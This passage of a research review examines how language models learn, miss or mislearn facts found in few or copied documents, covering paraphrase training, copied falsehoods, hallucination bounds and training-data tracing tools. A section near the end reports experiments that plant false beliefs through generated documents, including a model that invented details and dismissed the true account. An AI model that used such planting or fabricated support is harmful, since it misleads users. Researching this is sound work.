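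Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned general patterns in the invented text. Flaws in the questions may have contributed to this result. The same wrong option, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of them, and a model could learn to reject it without learning any facts. The model often chose this option before training, including in about a quarter of the cases where it then learned to answer a question about a trained event correctly.

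The researchers acknowledge a further problem with the fact-list comparison. There were only 100 lists, about 66 of them in the training set, and far more documents. Because invented text always made up the same share of each batch, the models went through the lists many more times. The lists differed from the documents in number, repetition and format, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The questions also came from the documents, which may contain details that the lists lack. So *FictionalQA* shows clearly that models that memorize text faster don't always answer questions about it better, but it is weak evidence that uniform wording is the reason.

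### When rewording helps

The experiments so far seem to disagree about paraphrases, which greatly changed the results in Allen-Zhu and Li's work but made little difference by the end of Chang and colleagues' experiments. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its parameters. They continued training OLMo 2 models on recent documents the models had not seen. One group of models trained repeatedly on the original text, and another alternated between the original and nine paraphrases.

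With 64 sequences per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw only the original wording improved at questions requiring inference for about 20 exposures, then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. Larger batches also prevented the sharp decline, probably because they contain more ordinary text. At 256 sequences per batch, repeating the original worked almost as well as paraphrasing for inference, and better than paraphrasing for facts stated in the documents in the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Paraphrasing slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model and helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters.

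Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048, so their results fit this pattern. The studies also differed in other ways, such as model size and how densely the facts appeared in training, so batch size may not be the whole explanation. But if it explains much of the difference, simple rewording should add little in the training of commercial models, which typically uses large batches.

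Deeper changes to the text helped even with large batches. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed the original training of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with 1,024 sequences per batch. Every version of the training contained the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows the results for filling in the missing last words of near-verbatim sentences and for answering two kinds of multiple-choice question.

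| Training text | Log-probability of the missing words | Stated facts correct | Inferences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

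A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gave the missing words a higher probability. The model trained only on the rewritten versions never saw the originals. Of the four trained models, it was the worst at supplying their exact words but the best at answering questions about the originals.

The questions and answers in the rewritten versions might explain the result, because they could have prepared the model for the test, but textbook chapters and blog posts worked about as well in a separate comparison. The phrases that the tests asked for also appeared less often in the rewritten versions than in the originals, so the rewritten versions did not simply give away the answers.

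The rewriting model produced all of the versions from a single document, and how much it already knew about the subject had no clear effect on the results. A model therefore doesn't need independent sources to learn a fact well, and fluent, flexible answers are no better than recitation as a sign that a fact has many sources. If dozens of travel writers retell the Thornley Wick page in their own words, a model may become very good at answering questions about the footbridge, while all of its knowledge still depends on the history society.

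### When the copied claim is false

Suppose the footbridge dates from 1878, but the history society misread the ledger and gave the year as 1887. If 200 sites copy the society's page, 201 pages give 1887. One pamphlet, based on the builder's accounts, gives 1878. Other things being equal, a model that predicts this text as well as possible will give 1887 a probability of 201/202, or 99.5%. A reader who knew about the copying would count the 201 pages as one source and the pamphlet as another.

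If the 201 writers had each misread the ledger independently, their mistakes would probably have differed, and no single wrong year would have appeared in so many accounts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a related effect in small models trained on contradictory answers. A model with 86 million parameters preferred correct answers to random errors 59% of the time, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The paper proposes that random errors are harder for a model to predict than errors that follow a consistent pattern, so training would not filter out a coherent set of false answers. Copying makes errors consistent, and a model has no general rule for dates that would favor the right one.

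*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that repeating false claims in models' further training shifted probability from the correct answer to the false one, rather than making the models less certain. The shift carried over to other prompts and languages. But as Metales and colleagues point out, the experiments did not compare copies with independent sources.

Metales and colleagues made a closer comparison, but they mostly put the reports in the prompt, not in the training text. They asked four models to judge whether 320 claims were true. Of these, 160 were about invented people, with 80 false and 80 that the researchers had designated as true. The other 160 concerned well-known facts. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim with one or more news reports that repeated it. The table gives the share of the 80 false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

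| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labeled as one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of these claims. The two smaller models accepted them far more often after three copies from three outlets than after one report, and a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim after a single report. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but it also rejected the true claims about invented people. The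 note seems to have acted as a warning, because the model accepted claims less often after three labeled copies than after one unlabeled report.

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had no other knowledge of them. The higher acceptance rates therefore show how persuasive repetition was, not that the models became worse at judging which claims were false. More copies weren't always more persuasive. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims. The models were harder to convince of claims that contradicted well-known facts, and phi4 accepted 7% of these without a report and 24% with three copies.

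The researchers then simulated a model that keeps learning from a stream of news. A judge decided which claims to accept, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the accepted claims. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine changes to known facts and 171 false claims. About half of the false claims concerned invented people, and the others contradicted known facts. In the main test, each false claim appeared in one original report and ten exact copies.

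Accepting any claim with three reports was the worst policy. It accepted every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. This is strong evidence against using document counts to measure reliability. The success of requiring two separate origins depended on how well copies were detected. The detector missed 8% of copies, and each missed copy was counted as a separate origin. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and this policy accepted 57% of the false claims.

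Removing the detected copies and letting a language model judge what was left worked better. With phi4 as the judge, acceptance of copied falsehoods fell from 57% to 33%, while acceptance of true claims fell only from 51% to 50%. The learning model absorbed 51% of the false claims about invented people, down from 83%. Across all four judges, acceptance of copied falsehoods fell by 10 to 24 percentage points.

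Repetition mattered much less once a claim had been accepted. The learning model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained on each claim only at the first report, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the system also replayed accepted claims from a store during later training, so even a claim accepted once could be repeated many times. The result therefore doesn't show that a single exposure in ordinary training would have the same effect as eleven.

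In a final test, Metales and colleagues inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the copy detectors on them. To catch rewording, they added a detector that compares the names, numbers and other specific details in two articles. With phi4 as the judge, removing copies reduced acceptance of reworded falsehoods from 67% to 14%. Journalists usually add details of their own when they rewrite a wire story or press release, and the new detector was much worse at recognizing these rewrites. In a separate sample of 63 pairs of source and rewrite, it caught only 17%. Removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets agreed on a falsehood without copying each other, because nothing in their text distinguished them from independent sources.

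## Whether facts found in few documents are answered less accurately

Researchers have shown that language models answer questions about rarely mentioned facts less accurately than questions about common ones. They did not test whether the models could recite anything, so this evidence bears only on the second link of the proposal. A model can recite the Thornley Wick page only if it has learned it, so recitation cannot be used to detect errors that arise because the model never learned the page.

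### Accuracy by document count

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training corpora. They used a program to label the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. They also checked one counted document by hand for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only about three documents that give the answer.

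BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents named both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Counts of documents that named only one of the two predicted accuracy much less well. Among questions with fewer than five documents naming both, these counts had no relation to accuracy. So a large amount of text about Tower Bridge does not help a model answer a question about an obscure fact about it.

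To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate.

The researchers also tested whether the documents cause the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus and chose 100 questions from each range of document counts. They then deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents, which supports a causal link. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already answered them badly.

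For those questions, having a few relevant documents was little better than having none. The model had trained on the documents once and mostly failed to learn from them. This is good evidence that models of that size lacked knowledge of rare facts, but not that the rare facts they did learn were unreliable. A passage that a model can recite is among the minority it learned well, so average accuracy on rare facts may be a poor guide to accuracy on recited ones.

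The study also provides little evidence about facts found in exactly one document, because most of the trivia questions concerned facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. The researchers dropped questions with no relevant documents. They counted each copy of a page in the corpus as a separate document, so the curve doesn't distinguish facts copied from one source from facts that several sources reported independently.

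Giving the model a source to read removed most of the disadvantage for rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, GPT-Neo models did best on the rarest facts, as people had. In a more realistic test, a keyword search chose three Wikipedia paragraphs for the prompt. This raised accuracy at every document count, and most of all for rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding text about them. One document can therefore be enough for a correct answer if it is in the prompt. But the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, so the test could not detect errors in the source.

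### Rare facts in newer models

The accuracy of BLOOM models on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and extended it to larger models. By this estimate, a BLOOM model would have needed more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest one had, to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Adding more text of the same kind also looked unpromising, because facts that were rare in one corpus tended to be rare in the others.

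That extrapolation assumed that models would change only in size, but they have since improved in other ways, including by reasoning before they answer. Tests by Calderon and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had learned nearly all of a set of Wikipedia facts but mainly had trouble retrieving them, and that reasoning made retrieval easier.

Models with public training data show a similar difficulty with rare facts. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 models could often recognize rare facts among multiple-choice options but could not reliably produce them. For the rarest facts, a simple classifier reading the models' internal states ranked far above the models' own answers. The difference between the information the models held and what they expressed was clear at 7 billion parameters, smaller at 13 billion and, for academic material the models had trained on, reversed at 32 billion.

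Prompting the OLMo 2 models to reason step by step did not remove the gap between common and rare facts. This may not contradict the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because their developers trained them to reason and the two sets of facts differ. Outside researchers can't settle the matter by repeating Kandpal and colleagues' document count, because the training corpora of the leading models are not public. Newer models clearly know more, but nobody has measured how accurately they answer questions about facts found in only a handful of documents.

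### What the singleton rate predicts

Statistical theory offers a separate reason to expect errors where facts are rare. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts, which no rule can supply, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday or who paid for a footbridge. They assumed ideal training text, with no errors and at most one such fact per document. They also assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that a model has no grounds for thinking one unseen statement likelier than another. Under these conditions, a model whose probabilities are accurate must produce false statements at a rate close to the singleton rate or higher:

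singleton rate = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of training observations).

This is because the share of singletons indicates how much the corpus has missed. Suppose someone removes one birthday announcement at random from a large collection. The remaining documents will lack that person's birthday only if the announcement was a singleton. If 20% of the announcements are singletons, about 20% of removals will eliminate a birthday from the collection, and about 20% of new announcements should concern people the collection has never covered. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

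Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With *N* training observations and at least *E* wrong answers to every question, they proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, and is the difference between their total probability in the model and in the source of the training text. It should be small for a base model. If it were large, multiplying the model's probabilities for those answers by a constant would improve its predictions, and training would already have made that change.

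Take an invented corpus with 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/*E* is about 0.005, and the term for the size of the corpus is about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − *δ* = 0.18 − *δ*.

A perfectly calibrated model would give wrong birthdays at least 18% of the time, and a model with a *δ* of 0.05 at least 13% of the time. These rates assume that each person comes up in questions as often as in the text, so famous people count for more. The singleton rate of 20% is a share of statements, and the share of people whose birthday is stated only once can be much higher. If the 80 million statements that aren't singletons cover 4 million people, 20 times each, then 20 million of the 24 million people, or 83%, have their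 birthday stated only once.

The theorem's unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, so it doesn't imply that the model will get those 20 million birthdays wrong. The singletons serve only to estimate how often questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing. Kalai and colleagues show this with a calibrated learner that nearly achieves the lowest possible error rate. It memorizes every answer in its training data, including those it saw once, and gets all of them right, so it would answer the question about Edith Marrable correctly after reading one page. When a birthday is missing, it either declines to answer, at the same rate as the training text, or picks a date at random.

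The theory therefore gives no reason to distrust an answer just because the model learned it from one document. Recitation even suggests that the fact is not among the missing facts. The bound is also about error-free text, so it can't show whether the history society misread its ledger.

Some unseen statements are true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions leave a model almost nothing to discover, because they make every unseen statement almost certainly false. In science, known facts make some unseen candidates more plausible than others. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results published after the models' knowledge ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries.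 A high singleton rate is thus a sign that a lot remains unknown, and how well a model can guess the unknown facts depends on whether the subject has patterns, which are missing in cases like the name of a footbridge's donor.

Developers can also train a model out of the hallucination that the bound describes. A model that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others never hallucinates, although it is badly calibrated by the theorem's definition. Chatbots have only partly stopped guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave dates in July, June and January, though his birthday is in autumn. They blame tests that reward guessing, and found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong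 answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

### Testing the bound by repeating training text

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by changing how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence from only the one before it. Each fact was a list from a film database, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

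They then trained language models further on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less when writing biographies freely and were better at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Every training set contained 10,000 examples, so a set with fewer singletons also had fewer different people and repeated each one more often. The models may have done better partly because this made the facts easier to learn, and not only because less was missing from the training data.

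The bound implies that a model can hallucinate less if it becomes less calibrated. Miao and Kearns produced this effect in the model T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on the prompted completions stayed about the same as before the repetition, whereas it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

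The result does not consistently hold for models like today's chatbots. T5 has one component that processes the input and another that generates the output, whereas GPT-2, like most current language models, has a single component that predicts the next token. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages made no difference in any model.

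Miao and Kearns think that repetition reduces errors by making the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so that when it writes freely it produces them more often and produces facts it has barely learned less often. If so, the model would make fewer errors without becoming more accurate about rare people, which would not help a user who asks specifically about Edith Marrable. Repeating the singletons themselves might help more, as Miao and Kearns suggest, but they did not try it.

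### Facts that a model has seen but not stored

Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training data. They use academic references as an example, since even an uncited paper usually appears on several websites. Yet most of the references that Niimi collected from GPT-4.1 contained errors. Kalai and Vempala allow for other causes of error, such as a model with too little capacity to store everything in its training data.

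*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, from October 2026, develops this explanation mathematically. It imagines a large set of claims in which a few are true at random, and a model that sees every true claim in training. The model gives each claim a score and accepts those above a threshold. If the scores carry an average of *b* bits of information per fact and the model accepts every true claim, then the share of false claims it also accepts is at least about

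2⁻ᵇ.

With 5 bits per birthday, the model would accept at least 1 in 32 wrong dates, or about 11 of the 364 for each person. With 8.5 bits it would accept about one wrong date per person, and with 12 bits it would accept one for about every 11 people. (The formula is exact only when true claims are a vanishing share of the total, so these figures are approximate.)

Rules save memory because a model can use them to infer facts it hasn't stored. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned how family relations combine can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. But it still has to store the two isolated facts, and the rules take up memory too. In experiments on artificial family-like relations, the number of isolated facts was held fixed while the number of rules was raised from 16 to 6,400. Models of a given size then accepted more false claims about the isolated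 facts, though the effect was smaller in larger models. A model can therefore be good at inference and still be bad at facts like the one about the footbridge, which nothing else implies.

This account explains how a model can make mistakes about facts it has seen, but it treats all isolated facts alike, so it does not predict which ones the model will fail to store when memory is short. Training strengthens a fact each time it appears, so the rarest facts probably get the least memory, which would fit BLOOM's accuracy curve. A model that can recite a passage has evidently used some of its memory to store it.

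### How many documents it takes to plant a claim

Researchers have also taught models false claims, so that a model that learns the claim gives wrong answers. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 generated documents per claim, which treated the false claim as true. The models typically began to answer as if the claim were true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Blatantly implausible claims needed more documents than plausible ones.

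The researchers kept the total amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents. This weakened the model's belief in some of the claims, though belief in the more plausible ones persisted. For one implausible claim, the model expressed belief in 80% of its open-ended answers when trained on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% when trained on 2,000.

A model should need far fewer documents than this to learn an obscure fact. Many of the planted claims contradicted something the model had already learned, but no other account of the footbridge contradicts the village page. In the *Hubble* experiments, one copy was sometimes enough. The number of documents needed depends heavily on what else the model was trained on.

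Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a model that would accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt each time. They then put one of 80 other false claims in the prompt and recorded how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. Their figures therefore don't measure how accurately a model answers questions about facts found in few documents, although they look like such a measurement at much lower document counts.

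| Documents per training claim | Acted on a new claim without citing the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

(The paper's text gives 0.08 as the result for one document, but its table lists that figure for the original model.) The model had not trained on any documents about the 80 claims, so the increase shows that it was learning to go along with its prompt. The increase is not evidence that 100 documents make a model believe a claim more than one document does.

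Both experiments show that a model can adopt a claim and build on it whether or not it is true. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the model carried a false claim into a programming task, invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. BLOOM's accuracy on trivia questions rose with the document count because most documents get those facts right. If the documents repeated a widespread myth instead, the model would be wrong more often as the count rose.

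When few documents contain a claim, the model may therefore not have learned it, or the documents may be wrong, which remains a risk even when the model has plainly memorized them. The evidence so far in this section is only about learning. None of these researchers measured whether claims found in few documents are false more often than claims found in many.

### One subject under several names

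A document count also depends on whether different names for the same thing are counted together. Kandpal and colleagues grouped mentions by the person, place or thing they refer to, so text about "the Bard" would count as text about Shakespeare. This makes sense if a model stores facts about Shakespeare equally well under every name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tests that assumption with RedirectQA, a set of questions about 14,672 facts. Each question appears with the subject's usual name and with at least one alternative, taken from Wikipedia redirects, the links that send readers from one title to another.

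All 13 models sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name in the question changed. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. In an earlier trial on a different set of questions, 23.7% of Pythia-12B's paired answers disagreed in this way. Changes in spelling or punctuation had little effect, while initials and other abbreviations had the largest. Larger models were usually more consistent.

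The researchers then compared accuracy with how often the entity appears under any of its names, and with how often the name used in the question appears. These two frequencies tend to rise together, so the table gives each one's correlation with accuracy in OLMo 2 models after adjusting for the other.

| Model size | Usual name: entity frequency | Usual name: name frequency | Other names: entity frequency | Other names: name frequency |
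|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 13 billion | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 32 billion | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

When a question uses an entity's usual name, the entity's total frequency in the training data helps predict accuracy, and the frequency of that name adds almost nothing. When the question uses another name, both frequencies help predict accuracy. Text that uses one name for a subject therefore partly helps the model answer questions that use a different one. If a question uses a rare name, counting all mentions of the entity will overstate how well the training data supports an answer, and counting only that name will understate it.

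All of these correlations are weak. Even 0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so either frequency would be a poor guide to a single answer. The true relationship may be stronger, because the researchers had to leave out names that never appeared in the text they searched, which left only about 14% of the question versions. For OLMo 2 they searched a tenth of the corpus, so they could easily have missed names that occur only a few times, which are the cases that matter most for the proposal.

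The entity frequencies also count mentions of the subject whether or not the answer appears in the same document. Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts stop predicting accuracy when fewer than five documents contain both the subject and the answer. To learn how many documents support the claim about Edith Marrable, a tester would need to find those that connect her with the footbridge, including any that use other names for either.

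## How to count the training documents behind an answer

To check whether an answer rests on few documents, an auditor would have to find the training documents that make the same claim, in any wording, and count their separate origins. The auditor would also have to show that the answer depends on those documents. Current tools find exact wording very quickly and group obvious copies fairly well, but they are much weaker at recognizing support that is worded differently, and no practical tool can establish what caused an answer.

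### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram*, a search engine by Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), does this with a suffix array. A suffix is the text from any position through to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of the suffixes in alphabetical order. In the eleven-word corpus "the flood took the bridge and the flood took the ferry", for example, the two suffixes that begin with "the flood" are next to each other in the list, so the tool can count them without reading the whole corpus.

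| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the flood took the ferry |
| 2 | 5 | bridge and the flood took the ferry |
| 3 | 11 | ferry |
| 4 | 2 | flood took the bridge and the flood … |
| 5 | 8 | flood took the ferry |
| 6 | 4 | the bridge and the flood took … |
| 7 | 10 | the ferry |
| 8 | 1 | the flood took the bridge and … |
| 9 | 7 | the flood took the ferry |
| 10 | 3 | took the bridge and the flood … |
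| 11 | 9 | took the ferry |

The suffix array is the middle column. Suffixes that start with the same words are sorted next to each other, so every occurrence of a phrase is in neighboring rows. To find "the flood took", the program looks at the middle row, row 6, which starts with "the bridge". That comes earlier in the alphabet, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 6. It keeps halving the remaining rows until it finds the first and last ones that start with the phrase, rows 8 and 9. The phrase therefore occurs 9 − 8 + 1 = 2 times, starting at words 1 and 7.

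Each step of the search halves the list, so about 41 steps are enough to find the first or last match in the list for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram counts a phrase in a corpus of that size in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. The program counts every occurrence, so a page that uses the phrase three times adds three to the count, but it can also retrieve the documents.

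### From an answer to its matches

A suffix array finds a phrase, but someone has to decide which phrases in an answer to look up. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) automated this choice in *OLMoTrace*, which highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including material from the later stages of training that turned the model into a chatbot.

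For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace first finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and occurs in the corpus. This takes one lookup per position. If the answer is "the flood took a barn" and the corpus is the eleven words above, the answer falls between rows 7 and 8 in the sorted list. It shares one word with the start of row 7 and three with the start of row 8, so the longest match is "the flood took". Starting from the second word gives "flood took", which OLMoTrace discards because it lies inside the longer match. Matches cannot run past the end of a sentence.

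Many of these matches are stock phrases. To remove them, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. If "of" makes up 2% of the corpus and "the" makes up 5%, "of the" scores 0.001. If "clockmaker" makes up one token in a million and "Edith" one in 100,000, "clockmaker Edith" scores 0.00000000001. Longer matches and rarer words have lower products. In the researchers' tests, this method led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest matches.

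For each remaining match, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches, then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher when they share words with the question and answer, especially rare words. In a test on 98 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds. An expert rated the relevance of documents from an earlier version on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43, so much of what a user sees is only loosely related to the answer.

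The number of documents OLMoTrace displays does not reliably indicate how many contain a claim, because it displays at most ten and keeps the longest match. If 15 consecutive words of an answer occur in 40 documents, and one of those documents also contains the next two words, OLMoTrace keeps the 17-word match and shows only that document. For this reason, most of its matches occur no more than ten times in the corpus, and a short list is normal even for a well-documented fact. To count the documents, an auditor has to choose the words that state the claim and search the index for them directly.

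Barmina and colleagues needed to trace 200,000 outputs for their experiments on copying. The OLMoTrace code is not public, so they wrote their own version, SimpleTrace, which processes outputs in large batches. In the mode they used, a match can continue past the end of a sentence, which keeps code and lists in one piece. SimpleTrace merges overlapping matches only if the combined passage occurs in the corpus, whereas OLMoTrace can highlight a merged passage that no document contains. SimpleTrace also looks up the whole output to detect complete copies. On 64 passages from the corpus of OLMo 3, SimpleTrace took 7.4 seconds and the researchers' reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141.3 seconds. SimpleTrace still retrieves at most ten documents per match and misses paraphrases.

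### Forty documents, three origins

In an invented example, a model writes, "Lightning put out the lamp at Skerrow Point on the night of 3 March 1974." A search finds this sentence in 40 training documents. Of these, 38 are copies of one news agency's report, including the agency's own page. The other two are a local newspaper article and a page by a lighthouse enthusiasts' club.

Raw counting returns 40. A user of OLMoTrace would see a random ten of them, and the chance that all ten are copies of the agency's report is

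(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56.

Near-duplicate grouping should return three. The detector that Metales and colleagues used on news articles splits the beginning of each article into all its runs of five words, then estimates

similarity = (runs found in both articles) / (runs found in either article).

It links two articles from different outlets if their similarity is at least about 0.6. If the agency's report has 300 different runs and a shortened reprint keeps 240 of them and adds nothing, the similarity is 240/300, or 0.8. The local article has 280 runs and shares only the one sentence with the report, which contains 11 runs. The two articles have 569 different runs between them, so the similarity is 11/569, or about 0.02, and the local article stays separate.

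The detector misses about 8% of lightly edited reprints, so it would fail to link about three of the 37 reprints to the original, which could raise the number of groups to six. It also links unrelated pages when they share boilerplate. Ignoring every line that occurs in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links in a labeled sample from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven correct links.

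Older and noisier text is harder to group. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people identify the reprints among 27,210 newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977. Cuts and scanning errors left 19% of the reprint pairs with no run of ten words in common. A search for an exact sentence would miss many of these copies. A neural network trained to recognize reprints scored 91.5 at grouping them, compared with 73.7 for the usual detection method, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels.

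Even perfect grouping does not show whether the local newspaper and the club took their information from the agency. The 15-word sentence is a clue that they did, since two people who researched the matter separately would rarely write the same sentence. Searching for an exact sentence therefore tends to find copies and miss independent accounts.

To look for a common origin, Metales and colleagues calculated the share of names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later of two articles that were missing from the earlier one. They treated the later article as a copy if the share was below 0.4. If the local article contains ten such details and three are new, the share is 0.3, and the article joins the agency's group. If five of the club's eight details are new, the share is 0.63, and the club stays separate, which leaves two origins.

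But a score of 0.63 is weak evidence that the club did its own research. In pairs of real articles that the researchers labeled by hand, the median score was 0.68 for independent reports and 0.57 for articles from the same source. The test wrongly flagged only one of the 100 independent pairs as sharing a source, but it misses most shared origins. Someone would have to read the club's page to find out where its information came from. The local newspaper, the agency and the club might also all have relied on one coastguard press release, so the 40 documents have at most three origins and possibly only one. Other documents may report the lightning strike in different words, and none of these methods would count them.

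### Support in other words

*SoftMatcha 2*, a search tool by Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), finds phrases even if some words have been changed, removed or added. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens, usually in less than 0.3 seconds. The researchers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into web text. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and SoftMatcha 2 flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real leaks.

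Eleven of those 29 were the same problem with different numbers. Such loose matching is useful for finding leaked test questions but risky for counting support, because a page that dates the footbridge to 1878 does not support a claim that it dates from 1887. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also returned "olympics silver medalist", with a similarity of 85%. The tool compares texts word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

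Researchers can also ignore wording and count the documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Labeling the names took them about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and most of the counted documents they checked lacked enough information to answer the question. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter rule and counts a fact only if both names occur in the same sentence. That should exclude many irrelevant documents, but it also excludes a page that names Edith Marrable in one sentence and the footbridge she paid for in the next.

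In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether a program can tell documents that support an answer from those that only resemble it. They further trained nine models on a collection of articles called FakeWiki and asked the models questions about it. The search collection also contained decoys, which covered the same topics but lacked the facts needed to answer. The researchers' ranking program scored 52.2 out of 100 for getting the right documents into its top ten, compared with 37.3 for the best existing search method. Even in this controlled setting, an auditor relying on the program would often miss the document that supports an answer.

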